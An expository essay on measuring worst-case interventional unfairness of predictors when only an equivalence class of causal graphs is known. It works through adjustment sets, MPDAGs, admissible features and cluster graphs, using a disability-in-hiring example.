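# Worst-case causal unfairness when the causal graph is only partly known

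## Interventional fairness and why data leave the causal graph partly open

An automated predictor is interventionally fair if setting a person's sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or disability, to another value would leave the distribution of its predictions unchanged. Whether a predictor meets this standard depends on causal relationships that ordinary records of people's features seldom fully determine. Analysts can often narrow the possibilities to a list of causal structures that fit the data equally well. A cautious approach is to compute the predictor's unfairness under each structure and report the largest value, the worst-case unfairness.

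An employer might score job applicants with a model that uses their prior qualifications, Z, where the sensitive attribute is disability, A. In the employer's data, disabled applicants have fewer qualifications on average, and two explanations fit. Disability may have held people back in schools and colleges that made no allowance for it, so that A causes Z. Alternatively, people with few qualifications may have gone into heavier, more dangerous work and become disabled there, so that Z causes A. A score that uses Z passes on an effect of disability if A causes Z, but not if Z causes A, because changing someone's disability status would then change neither the qualifications they already had nor their score. The association between A and Z can be exactly the same in both cases.

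Dropping disability from the model's inputs does not remove the problem, because other features can act as proxies for disability. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) mentions that even answers to personality tests can identify people with disabilities.

### Graphs, interventions and adjustment

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If no chain of arrows leads back to where it started, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables reachable from it by following arrows are its descendants. Because a DAG cannot contain feedback loops, it needs separate variables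 for separate dates to represent a labour market in which disability lowers qualifications and low qualifications also bring on disability.

The graph also includes the predictor, Ŷ. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) model it as a node that has the model's inputs as parents and has no children.

An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into A. The change can affect A's descendants, but all other variables stay the same. P(ŷ | do(a)) is the distribution of predictions in a population where everyone has A set to a, whereas P(ŷ | a) describes only the people who happen to have A = a. The two distributions can differ when a variable, called a confounder, causes both A and the prediction. The standard advice is to adjust for confounders but not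 for mediators, the variables through which a cause affects the outcome. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) repeats this advice for medical researchers.

Adjustment means applying the back-door formula:

P(ŷ | do(a)) = Σ_z P(ŷ | a, z) P(z)

Back-door adjustment is named after back-door paths, the routes between A and Ŷ that begin with an arrow into A. The variables in z must block these paths, and the parents of A always do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*. The derivation splits the population into groups that share the same values of A's parents. Within each group, only A's noise term determines who has A = a, so observing A = a and setting A = a give the same distribution of predictions. Setting A doesn't change its parents, so the groups keep their original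 shares, P(z). If A has no parents, no adjustment is needed, and P(ŷ | do(a)) equals P(ŷ | a).

In the disability example the direction of one arrow decides which version applies. If Z causes A, then Z is a confounder and the formula above holds with z as the qualifications. If A causes Z, then Z is a mediator, A has no parents, and

P(ŷ | do(a)) = P(ŷ | a) = Σ_z P(ŷ | a, z) P(z | a)

The two expressions differ only in their weights, which are P(z) in one and P(z | a) in the other. Suppose the score depends on Z alone. With the weights P(z), the result is the same for disabled and non-disabled applicants, so the effect is zero. With the weights P(z | a), the result generally differs between the two groups, because the disabled applicants have fewer qualifications.

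### The definition, with and without admissible features

In its simplest form, interventional fairness requires

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a'))

for every prediction y and every pair of values a and a'. Demographic parity, a common statistical standard, has the same shape with the do() removed: it compares the predictions for people who are disabled with those for people who are not. The employer's score would typically fail demographic parity whichever way the arrow ran. It fails interventional fairness only if A causes Z.

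Sometimes an effect of the sensitive attribute is acceptable. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, give the example of a construction company that hires partly on physical strength. Gender affects strength and strength affects the hiring decision, but strength is a valid criterion for the job, so the path from gender through strength to hiring does not count as discrimination. Strength is then an admissible feature, and the definition fixes admissible features by intervention too:

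P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x_ad)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a'), do(X_ad = x_ad))

where X_ad stands for the admissible features and the equality must hold at every value x_ad. Which features qualify is a legal or moral judgement that the user has to supply. It can matter more than the graph. If the employer may treat qualifications as admissible, the direction of the arrow between A and Z stops mattering in the two-variable example, because the intervention fixes Z either way and only the model's direct use of A remains.

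Fixing a feature by intervention differs from comparing people who share its value, as Salimi and colleagues show with a hypothetical college. Half the women and half the men are well qualified, and both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants. Department A nevertheless admits 80% of its female applicants and 100% of its male applicants, while department B admits 20% and 44.4%. The rates differ because half the women chose department A, but only a tenth of the men did, and all of those men were qualified. If an intervention sent everyone to department A, the department would admit half of each sex, so the process is fair when department is the admissible feature.

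The opposite error occurs in another invented college, where department A admits 80% of men and 20% of women, department B does the reverse, and the overall admission rate is 32% for both men and women. This college counts as fair under the simple definition but unfair under the version with department as an admissible feature.

Examples like this led Salimi and colleagues to define interventional fairness more strictly than is now usual. They required the equality to hold no matter which other variables were also fixed, and they called the version with admissible features "justifiable fairness". Kilbertus and colleagues wrote the simple equation for proxies of the sensitive attribute, such as a name, rather than for the attribute itself. More recent work on partly known graphs, by Zuo and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Chikahara (2026) in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, uses "interventional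 fairness" for the single equality, with or without admissible features.

All of these are standards for groups. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced a standard for individuals, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. Checking this requires the model's equations, or strong assumptions about them, whereas interventional fairness requires only distributions. But interventional fairness can miss effects on different people that cancel out. Salimi and colleagues imagine an admissions process that depends on gender and an unrecorded coin flip, admitting only men on heads and only women on tails. Setting everyone's gender to male would admit half of the applicants, as would setting it to female, but switching any applicant's gender would change that applicant's result.

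### Whether one can intervene on disability or sex at all

Researchers cannot change an applicant's sex or disability in an experiment, but that alone is a weak objection to studying the effects of these traits. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, borrow a comparison with smoking. Researchers cannot order people to smoke, but they still learn the effects of smoking by comparing similar smokers and non-smokers.

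Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each mechanism can be changed without changing the others. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to have that sex in a given society, so there is no separate "sex" to change first. Mossé and colleagues compare this to colour and shade. Turning a red object blue necessarily changes its shade, but the colour does not cause the shade. They list disability among the attributes that many people regard as socially constructed in this way. If exclusion from education is part of what makes a physical condition a disability, then no causal arrow runs between A and Z in either direction, and trying both directions does not help.

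One kind of reply is to intervene instead on something that people can change. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend proxies, such as names or the languages spoken at home. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* cites self-reported race on a job application as an intervention that other researchers consider well defined. Audit studies already work this way. Mossé and colleagues describe the best-known one, in which experimenters put randomly chosen names on résumés, and white-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. But changing the disability box on the employer's form doesn't change the applicant's schooling, so this intervention detects only the model's direct use of the box and misses any disadvantage that reached the score through qualifications.

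Mossé and colleagues instead treat the attribute as a summary of lower-level facts about a person, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Intervening on the attribute means changing those facts enough to change the summary. The analyst has to write down which facts make up the attribute, and the different ways of changing them must have roughly the same effect on the outcome. This reply seems better for present purposes because it lets disability affect later schooling. Some difficulty remains, because whatever the analyst counts as part of A can no longer appear elsewhere in the graph as an effect of A, and deciding what to count is partly a normative question. Anyone who reports an interventional figure ought to say what do(A = a) would change about a person.

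### What data can and cannot settle

With only A and Z in the dataset, no quantity of data reveals which causes which. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, make the point with Bayes' law:

P(a) P(z | a) = P(a, z) = P(z) P(a | z)

For any model with A → Z, some model with Z → A produces the same joint distribution. Strong assumptions about the form of the equations can make the direction identifiable, but analysts often have no grounds for them.

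Other variables sometimes help determine the direction of the link between A and Z. Let W be the distance from an applicant's childhood home to the nearest college, and suppose that W and A each have a direct link with Z but none with each other. Of the four ways to direct these two links, three (W → Z → A, W ← Z → A and W ← Z ← A) make W and A associated in the whole population but independent among people with the same qualifications. In the fourth, W → Z ← A, distance and disability are independent in the whole population but associated among people with the same qualifications. For example, among applicants without a degree, those who grew up beside a college are more likely to have faced some other obstacle, such as a disability. If tests on the data find this last pattern, they show that A causes Z, but if they find the other pattern, the direction stays open.

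A DAG's skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads removed. A v-structure consists of two arrows pointing into the same variable from variables that have no direct link between them. Verma and Pearl proved that two DAGs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same skeleton and v-structures. Such DAGs form an equivalence class. *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* (2026) states the standard result that observational data identify a DAG only up to its class.

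Researchers draw the whole class as one graph, the completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG. It has an arrow where every member of the class has that arrow, and a plain line where the direction differs between members. For the three chain-like graphs above, the CPDAG is W – Z – A. The v-structure is alone in its class, so its CPDAG is the DAG itself. A CPDAG can also contain arrows outside any v-structure, because reversing them would create a new v-structure or a cycle. *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge* (Meek, 1995) gives three rules for finding these arrows. Applying the rules repeatedly to the correct skeleton and v-structures yields the CPDAG.

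Knowledge from outside the data can direct further edges. In W – Z – A, we know from common sense that a person's qualifications (Z) cannot alter where that person grew up (W), so the first edge must be W → Z. This also determines the second edge, because an arrow from A to Z would form a v-structure with W → Z, and the tests have already excluded one there. The second edge must therefore be Z → A, so the employer's use of qualifications passes on no effect of disability (A).

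Adding background knowledge and working out everything that follows from it produces a maximally oriented PDAG, or MPDAG. This step uses Meek's fourth rule. A CPDAG is an MPDAG with no background knowledge, and a DAG is an MPDAG with no undirected edges. Zuo and colleagues think background knowledge is unlikely to reduce a class to one DAG in practice, so some undirected edges usually remain.

### The standing assumptions

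Inferring a graph from data in this way depends on assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data. One is that there are no hidden common causes. Childhood poverty might raise the risk of disability and lower qualifications. If nobody recorded it, a procedure that assumes no hidden causes will link A and Z. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) illustrates this with a similar graph. If poverty explains the whole association, A → Z and Z → A are both wrong.

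The methods also assume no selection bias, meaning that the way people entered the dataset did not create associations among the features. A dataset that contains only applicants who passed an earlier screening probably violates this assumption.

Faithfulness, the remaining assumption, means that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure rather than from numerical coincidence. It would fail if disability affected some feature both directly and through qualifications, and the two effects cancelled exactly, so that disability and the feature looked unrelated. Verma and Pearl cite an argument that such exact coincidences have probability zero under reasonable conditions.

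That argument is weaker for the predictor than for the features, because people design the predictor. A designer who wants fair predictions may deliberately tune it so that opposing influences cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people build predictors. It would therefore be unwise to infer Ŷ's place in the graph from independence tests.

The analyst knows how the model computes Ŷ, and can add it to the graph with an arrow from every feature. An arrow here means only that the model may use the feature. Zuo and colleagues prove that if an MPDAG describes the features, adding Ŷ and its incoming arrows gives an MPDAG for the features and Ŷ together. Their proof uses Meek's rules. Any v-structure that Ŷ adds has its arrows meeting at Ŷ, and since Ŷ has no outgoing arrows, the rules can use Ŷ only to direct edges that touch it. The undirected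 edges among the features therefore stay undirected.

For the employer with no further variables, the combined graph has arrows from A and from Z to Ŷ and a plain line between A and Z. A has either no parents or only Z as a parent, so the candidate adjustment sets are the empty set and {Z}. Each gives the right answer in one of the two possible graphs. A sensitive attribute with more plain lines attached can have many more possible parent sets, though the class rules out some combinations of arrows.

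## Listing the candidate adjustment sets

The edges that touch A show whether the list has only one entry. If all of them are directed, A has the same parents in every graph of the class, so M is 1 and the analyst can apply the back-door formula once. If even one is undirected, the data generally cannot determine how A affects Ŷ.

Zuo and colleagues derive this check from Emilija Perković's 2020 theorem. Under the theorem, the effect of A on an outcome is unidentifiable if some path from A to the outcome begins with an undirected edge and could carry an effect. Unidentifiable means that two graphs in the class can fit the same data but imply different effects. For an ordinary outcome, an undirected edge at A may not be on any such path. But Ŷ has an incoming arrow from every feature, so any undirected edge A – B starts such a path, A – B → Ŷ. Undirected edges that do not touch A do not prevent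 identification.

The check is about predictors in general, so a particular predictor can fail it without being unfair. For example, a score that uses only the distance from the applicant's childhood home to a college has zero unfairness under every candidate set, because disability cannot affect that distance in any graph of the class.

Many sensitive attributes pass the check because nothing else in the data could have caused them. Analysts usually assume this for sex and race, and it holds for age. All edges at A then point away from it, so the only candidate is the empty set and no adjustment is needed. Without admissible features, interventional fairness is then the same as demographic parity, regardless of the rest of the graph.

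Two of the three real datasets that Li and colleagues used are of this kind. The sensitive attribute is race in COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants, and sex in Adult, which covers incomes. Each dataset has only one set to consider, so results on them cannot show whether taking a maximum over several sets is worthwhile. The third dataset, OULAD, has records of 32,593 students at the Open University. Its sensitive attribute is disability, which can have causes among the other features. The same is true of other attributes that people can acquire or lose, such as religion, marital status and citizenship.

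### Why parent sets are enough

When an undirected edge does touch A, listing every DAG in the class and adjusting for A's parents in each is mostly unnecessary work. The back-door formula with A's parents holds in every DAG, and the probabilities in it come from the data, so two DAGs in which A has the same parents give the same effect, however much they differ elsewhere.

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, used this fact to build a method now known as IDA. They wanted to know which genes of a bacterium affect its production of vitamin B2, and had measurements from almost the whole genome. Listing all the graphs works for about ten variables or fewer but quickly becomes infeasible with more. IDA instead lists the possible parent sets of one variable and estimates that variable's effect once for each set.

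Maathuis and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same distinct effects as going through all the graphs. It loses only the number of graphs that produce each effect, which matters for an average over graphs but not for a maximum. Whereas worst-case unfairness uses the largest effect, they used the smallest in absolute value as a lower bound on a gene's importance, to decide which genes to test experimentally.

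### Which variables can be parents together

Any variable that is a parent of A in every graph of the class is a definite parent and belongs to every candidate set. The uncertainty concerns A's neighbours, the variables that share an undirected edge with A. The analyst picks a set S of these neighbours, directs their edges into A, and directs the remaining neighbours' edges out of A.

In a CPDAG, this choice is possible if and only if every two variables in S are adjacent (joined by an edge of any kind). Two non-adjacent variables with arrows into A would form a v-structure that the class does not have. Definite parents need no separate check, because if one were not adjacent to a neighbour, Meek's rules would already have directed the edge between A and that neighbour away from A.

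In a CPDAG, passing this check is also enough to ensure that the choice of S doesn't force a cycle or a new v-structure further from A. This is because every loop of four or more variables in the undirected part of a CPDAG has a shortcut across it. Any group of mutually adjacent variables can therefore come first in an order where each later variable's earlier neighbours are all adjacent to one another. The analyst can put S first, A next and the other variables afterwards, then direct each undirected edge from the earlier variable to the later one. A's neighbours in S become its parents and its other neighbours become its children, without creating a new v-structure anywhere in the graph.

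Background knowledge can break this guarantee. Suppose A has undirected edges to B and C, and the analyst learns that C causes B. Choosing B as A's only parent passes the adjacency check but creates the cycle B → A → C → B. Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis (2017), in *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge*, give an example in which the CPDAG rule returns four parent sets, one of which is impossible for this reason.

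Fang and He showed in 2020 that, in an MPDAG, choosing S must also not create a directed triangle through A. The analyst therefore rejects S if A would point to a variable that has an arrow into a member of S.

This extra check is unnecessary if the background knowledge is only a time order that sorts all the variables into periods, as Bang and Didelez (2023) show in *Do we become wiser with time?* A time order that puts C before B must also assign A to a period. If A is in the same period as C, it comes before B, so the edge between A and B becomes A → B. If A is in the same period as B, it comes after C, so the edge between A and C becomes C → A. The troublesome case, in which both edges at A are undirected, therefore cannot arise.

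Li and colleagues combine the rules in the following procedure:

1. Add the background knowledge to the CPDAG and apply Meek's rules to get the MPDAG. Stop if a claimed arrow contradicts the graph.
2. Go through all the subsets S of A's neighbours, including the empty one.
3. Direct the edges between S and A into A, and A's other undirected edges out of A. Discard S if this creates a new v-structure at A or a directed triangle through A.
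4. Add the definite parents to each remaining S and record the result as candidate set m.
5. For each candidate set, fit a model of the propensity, the probability that A takes a given value given the variables in the set.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the paper's separate pseudocode for graphs without background knowledge records only S. Anyone who follows that pseudocode exactly will leave out the definite parents and fail to block the back-door paths that run through them. The formulas in the main text do include the definite parents.

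### A worked example

Suppose that in the employer's data, disability (A) has undirected edges to past occupation (B), qualifications (C) and exercise (D). B and C also share an undirected edge, and D is adjacent only to A. There are 16 ways to direct the four edges, and 8 of them give a graph in the class.

The three neighbours have eight subsets. D is not adjacent to B or C, so it cannot be a parent together with either of them, which rules out {B, D}, {C, D} and {B, C, D}. The other five are possible parent sets. The table gives the number of graphs with each parent set, first without background knowledge and then with one added fact.

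| Parents of A | No background knowledge | B causes A | C causes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {C} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {D} | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| {B, C} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All graphs | 8 | 3 | 4 |

If accident records establish that heavy work causes disability, B becomes a definite parent of A. Meek's rules then direct A → D, since an arrow from D would form a v-structure with B → A. The only edge at A that is still undirected is the one between disability and qualifications, so the candidates are {B} and {B, C}. If we instead learn that qualifications affect occupation, the number of graphs halves, but the triangle check removes only one set, {B}.

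Undirected edges far from A can add many graphs to the class without adding any possible parent sets of A. Suppose the data also contain five features that are all joined to one another by undirected edges and have no link to A, B, C or D. Those edges can be directed in 120 ways without creating a cycle, so the class grows from 8 graphs to 960, but A still has five possible parent sets.

The number of candidate sets depends on how many neighbours A has. In a CPDAG, k neighbours give at least k + 1 sets, if no two neighbours are adjacent, and at most 2^k, if they are all adjacent to each other. In Chikahara's simulations with grouped variables, M reached 64 in some dense graphs, but denser graphs had fewer candidate sets on average because fewer of the edges at A were undirected.

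Different adjustment sets can give the same result. If the score does not depend on exercise, adjusting for {D} gives the same result as adjusting for nothing, because exercise is independent of occupation and qualifications among people with the same disability status. Five adjustment sets may therefore give only four distinct values.

The local rule also produces a list when the learned graph is invalid. The PC algorithm, a widely used procedure for learning a CPDAG from independence tests, can return an undirected square of four variables with no diagonal. Any way of directing the square's edges creates a cycle or a v-structure. Maathuis and colleagues point out that this is a problem for listing whole graphs but not for the local rule. The analyst can therefore get a normal-looking list of parent sets that belong to no graph in any class, so the validity of the learned graph is worth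 checking separately.

### Fixing admissible features as well

The definition with admissible features involves intervening on those features as well as on A, so the identification check applies to all of them together. No undirected edge may link a variable that the intervention fixes to one that it leaves free. An undirected edge between A and an admissible feature is harmless, because the intervention fixes both. But the effect can now be unidentifiable even when A has no causes. For example, if A is sex, and strength is admissible and has an undirected edge to exercise, the effect is unidentifiable.

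A more serious difficulty is that sometimes no single adjustment set gives the right answer, even if the analyst knows the whole graph. Suppose disability (A) affects whether an applicant has a degree (L), and having a degree affects whether the applicant passes a skills test (T). The test is an admissible feature, but the degree is not. In the data, 70% of non-disabled applicants (A = 0) and 30% of disabled applicants (A = 1) have a degree. The score is 0.1 + 0.5L.

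Fixing the test result does not change this score, which depends only on the degree. The average score would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 if an intervention made everyone non-disabled, and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 if it made everyone disabled, so the true gap is 0.2.

The degree (L) affects both the test and the score, so it is a confounder for the test, and the usual advice is to adjust for it. But the degree is also a mediator between disability and the score. Adjusting for it gives disabled and non-disabled applicants the same overall share of degrees, which makes the gap 0 and removes the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

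Leaving L out is also wrong, because the analyst then compares disabled and non-disabled applicants with the same test result, and that result carries information about the degree. If 80% of people with a degree pass the test and 20% of people without one do, the estimated gap is about 0.14.

The correct formula takes the variables in causal order:

P(ŷ | do(a), do(t)) = Σ_l P(ŷ | a, t, l) P(l | a)

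The weights P(l | a) make the degree depend on disability but not on the test, which comes later. The formula is a case of a general rule called truncated factorisation. One writes the joint distribution as a product of each variable's probability given its parents, deletes the factors for the variables that the intervention fixes, and substitutes their fixed values. If a feature Z caused both A and L, the formula would become Σ_z Σ_l P(ŷ | a, t, l, z) P(l | a, z) P(z).

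*Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) gives an example with six variables and linear equations. Raising X₁ by one unit raises the outcome by 1.49, but only by 0.99 if the intervention also fixes X₂. None of the 16 regressions of the outcome on X₁ and some subset of the other four variables gives 0.99. Because the equations are linear, one can instead subtract the part of the effect that passes through X₂. Raising X₁ by one unit raises X₂ by 1.25, and each unit of X₂ raises the outcome by 0.4, so the effect with X₂ fixed is 1.49 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.99.

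A single set is still enough in many cases. The parents of A and of the admissible features, excluding A and the admissible features themselves, together form a valid adjustment set if none of these parents is an effect of A or of an admissible feature. The degree fails this condition because it is a parent of the test and an effect of disability.

Nandy and colleagues also show that the joint effect depends on the graph only through the parents of the variables that the intervention fixes. The analyst can therefore go on listing parents instead of whole graphs, but has to list them jointly. Suppose the data reveal only A – L – T. Taken separately, A may have no parents or L as its parent, and so may T. They cannot both have no parents, because A → L ← T would be a new v-structure. Three combinations remain:

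| Graph | Parents of A | Parents of T | Share with a degree depends on | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → L → T | None | {L} | The value set for A | 0.2 |
| A ← L → T | {L} | {L} | Neither | 0 |
| A ← L ← T | {L} | None | The value set for T | 0 |

The worst case is 0.2, which is the true gap if disability affects who gets a degree. An analyst who adjusted for a single set would have reported 0 or 0.14. The value 0.14 is the answer for A → L ← T, the graph that the data rule out.

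Nandy and colleagues find the valid combinations in a CPDAG by first splitting its undirected part into connected pieces. They list all the graphs for each piece that contains a variable to be fixed, then freely combine graphs from different pieces. Perković and colleagues show that this method can fail in an MPDAG, where the undirected edges on their own may have no valid orientation.

Zuo and colleagues' approach works for both kinds of graph. They try every combination of directions for the undirected edges between fixed and free variables and keep the valid ones. Each valid combination gives an MPDAG in which a version of truncated factorisation yields the joint effect. They then average the unfairness over these MPDAGs, but an analyst could take the maximum instead.

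The methods that take a maximum over adjustment sets have not dealt with features like the degree. In a footnote, Li and colleagues propose including admissible features in A because the two interventions are symmetric. If disability and the test are combined into one variable, the degree is both a cause and an effect of that variable. Adjusting for the combined variable's outside parents then means adjusting for the degree, which gives a gap of 0. Chikahara notes that the public code for Li and colleagues' method does not support admissible features.

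Chikahara's method supports admissible features by using the joint probability of a and x_ad given one adjustment set. This is correct whenever a valid set exists. The paper explains how to find sets that block the back-door paths from A and adds that the same procedure applies to the admissible features, but it does not discuss features that lie between A and the admissible features. In the degree example, deleting the factors for A and T means weighting each applicant by 1 / [P(a) P(t | l)]. With L as the adjustment set, Chikahara's formula gives 1 / [P(a | l) P(t | l)], and replacing P(a) with P(a | l) removes the effect of disability.

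The hiring example in Chikahara's paper may have the same problem. An admissible physical test score depends on gender, medical results and education, and gender plausibly affects the medical results too.

Chikahara also ran simulations with admissible features and measured unfairness using the true equations, so the results would include any harm from a wrong adjustment. The method still had the lowest average unfairness across the random graphs. In the smallest linear setting, its average was 0.058, compared with 0.083 to 0.099 for the other methods that tried to limit unfairness. But the published averages combine graphs with and without a feature like the degree, so they give little reassurance to an analyst whose graph has one.

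## Listing candidate sets from a causal graph over groups of variables

All of these rules start from a learned graph, and a graph over many single variables is hard to learn accurately. The PC algorithm decides whether to keep the link between two variables by testing whether they are independent given various sets of other variables. In *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) point out that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of links at the best-connected variable. The number of tests their own algorithm needs depends instead on the size of the largest set of variables that all share undirected edges with one another, but they prove that every algorithm needs a number of tests that grows exponentially with that size. Tests on finite samples are sometimes wrong, and PC uses earlier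 results to choose later tests, so errors can build up.

Chikahara lists adjustment sets from a graph over groups of variables, which leaves an analyst fewer pairs to examine. With 45 features, there are 990 pairs of features, but if the features form 15 groups, there are only 105 pairs of groups.

In a cluster graph, each node is a group of variables, and an arrow runs from one group to another if any member of the first directly causes any member of the second. The analyst must choose groups that do not create a directed cycle. Suppose a dataset records disability at ages 20 and 40 and qualifications at age 30. Disability at 20 may lower qualifications at 30, and low qualifications may then lead to disability at 40. The individual variables form no cycle, but putting the two disability records in one group creates one, because arrows then run in both directions between that group and qualifications.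 Making each period a single group avoids this, because later variables cannot cause earlier ones.

### Learning the cluster graph

Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) introduced CLOC (Causal Learning Over Clusters) in *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Markovian Systems*. This method learns a cluster CPDAG, which works like an ordinary CPDAG but represents all the cluster graphs that imply the same conditional independences between groups.

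CLOC starts with an edge between every two groups and removes an edge whenever it finds other groups that make the pair independent. It then labels each trio of neighbouring groups with the independences found in the data, and directs edges using rules adapted from Meek's. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, but *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Non-Markovian Systems* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues) extends it to data that have them. It also assumes that the grouping is valid. *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) calls this assumption a significant bottleneck, because whether a grouping creates a cycle depends on the unknown graph.

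With d groups and at most p neighbours per group, CLOC's worst-case running time is on the order of d² · 2^p · (d + p²). Chikahara compares this with d_v² · 2^(p_v) for PC, where d_v is the number of variables and p_v is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. Grouping lowers the first factor but can raise the exponent, because a group inherits the links of all its members. For 45 variables with at most six neighbours each, the PC expression is about 130,000. For 15 groups, the CLOC expression is about 112,000 if p is 4 and 734,000 if p is 6. These comparisons are rough because the expressions leave out constant factors.

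In practice, CLOC has been faster than PC. Anand and colleagues simulated up to 256 variables in at most eight groups and found that PC needed exponentially more tests. Each of CLOC's tests between groups takes more work, because their implementation tests pairs of members until it finds a dependence, but the total running time was still lower. CLOC's graphs were about as accurate as those from running PC and then grouping the variables. Chikahara found CLOC more accurate than this alternative with 45 variables in 15 groups, but warns that the comparison is not entirely fair, because grouping PC's output can give something other than the cluster CPDAG even when every test is correct.

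Grouping variables discards information about causal direction. In the earlier example, where distance to the nearest college and disability both point into qualifications, tests on the three variables show that disability causes qualifications. If the analyst merges distance and qualifications into an "education" group, only two nodes remain and no test can determine the direction of the edge between them, so the number of candidate sets rises from one to two. Coarser groups can therefore make the worst case more pessimistic even when the learned graph is correct.

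### Why arrows between groups are not enough

When two unlinked variables both cause a third, they become associated among people who share its value. This may not happen when the third is a group of variables. Suppose people who live near an airport work more night shifts, tall people do more heavy lifting, and the analyst puts night shifts and lifting in a group called "work". Home location and height then both point into work, but through different members. If night shifts and lifting have no connection, home location and height are independent both in the whole population and among people with the same working conditions.

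The same two independences would appear if night workers moved house to be near the airport, which would reverse the first arrow. An algorithm that treated each group as an ordinary variable would find that home location and height are independent and would therefore direct both arrows into work, which would be wrong in this case.

CLOC therefore records the independences separately from the arrows, with a label called an independence arc on each trio of neighbouring groups. There are three types:

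| Arc | Outer groups before fixing the middle group | After fixing it | Arrows at the middle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| marg | Dependent | Independent | At least one points out |
| cond | Independent | Dependent | Both point in |
| never | Independent | Independent | Any combination |

In a larger graph, these comparisons also hold fixed whatever other groups are needed to separate the outer two.

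A never arc can have an exception. Suppose the work group also contains fatigue, which night shifts and lifting both cause, and fatigue leads to accidents, which are a separate group. Among people who have had an accident, those who never worked nights are more likely to have done heavy lifting, so home location and height become associated. CLOC adds a connection mark for accidents to the arc to show that fixing accidents can connect the outer groups. A separation mark covers the opposite exception, where a longer path looks open at every trio but is broken inside a group.

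### Which groups can be parents together

As with single variables, the analyst adds the definite parents of A to each possible set S of its undirected neighbours. Chikahara gives two conditions for S:

1. Every two groups in S are adjacent, or the arc between them at A is a never arc.
2. No directed path runs from a neighbour outside S to a member of S.

The second condition prevents cycles, as the triangle check does for single variables, but it covers directed paths of any length.

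The first condition is looser than the rule for single variables, because fixing a group A need not make two non-adjacent parents dependent, as fixing a single variable would. Suppose A contains two unconnected sensitive attributes, disability and marital status, and that exercise affects only disability and occupation affects only marital status. Fixing A then leaves exercise and occupation independent, so both can be parents. The candidates are the empty set, {exercise}, {occupation} and {exercise, occupation}, the last of which the rule for single variables would exclude.

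This extra freedom arises only when A has several members. Anand and colleagues note that a trio whose middle group has one variable behaves in the usual way, so an employer concerned only with disability can require adjacency again.

The two conditions can still admit impossible sets, because the second considers only arrows that CLOC has already drawn. Suppose four groups form a ring of undirected edges, A – P – Q – R – A, with a never arc at A and marg arcs at the other three. Anand and colleagues' rules leave every edge undirected. Choosing P as A's only parent passes both conditions and makes R a child of A. But two arrows cannot meet at a marg arc, so the remaining edges must run R → Q → P, which completes the cycle A → R → Q → P → A. The only possible parent set here is {P, R}. Impossible sets can inflate the worst case but do not reduce coverage, because the true parent set always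 passes both conditions if the cluster CPDAG is correct.

### Adding groups to the parents

Chikahara proves that the parents are a sufficient adjustment set if no connection mark in the graph includes any of them. Otherwise, fixing a parent might connect groups elsewhere, so an algorithm searches for more groups to add to the set.

The algorithm keeps a queue of pairs of adjacent groups. It begins with each parent that appears in a connection mark, paired with each of that parent's neighbours except A. For a pair (P, Q), it looks at every other neighbour R of Q and acts on the arc between P and R:

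- If the arc is marg, fixing Q blocks the path, so the algorithm adds Q to the adjustment set.
- If the arc is never, the algorithm also adds Q. If the arc has a connection mark for a group already in the set, it puts (Q, R) in the queue and continues along the path.
- If the arc is cond, the path is blocked only while Q and its descendants stay out of the set. The algorithm stops and returns "unidentifiable" if the set contains any of them, unless a separation mark shows that the path is broken anyway.

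When the queue is empty, the algorithm repeats the checks with the final set, because a group added late may have opened a path that passed an earlier check.

In the work example, suppose accidents cause disability, so the graph contains home location – work – height and work → accidents → disability. The only parent of disability is accidents, which appears in the connection mark on the never arc at work. The queue therefore starts with the pair (accidents, work). Work has two other neighbours, home location and height. Home location is associated with accidents until the working conditions are fixed, so the arc to home location is marg and the algorithm adds work. The arc to height is also marg and adds nothing new. No further pairs enter the queue, the final check succeeds, and the adjustment set is {accidents, work}.

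The answer "unidentifiable" is often conservative. A cluster CPDAG has undirected edges, so the algorithm cannot determine which groups are true descendants of Q. It treats every possible descendant as a descendant, and may therefore return "unidentifiable" because of a group that is not one.

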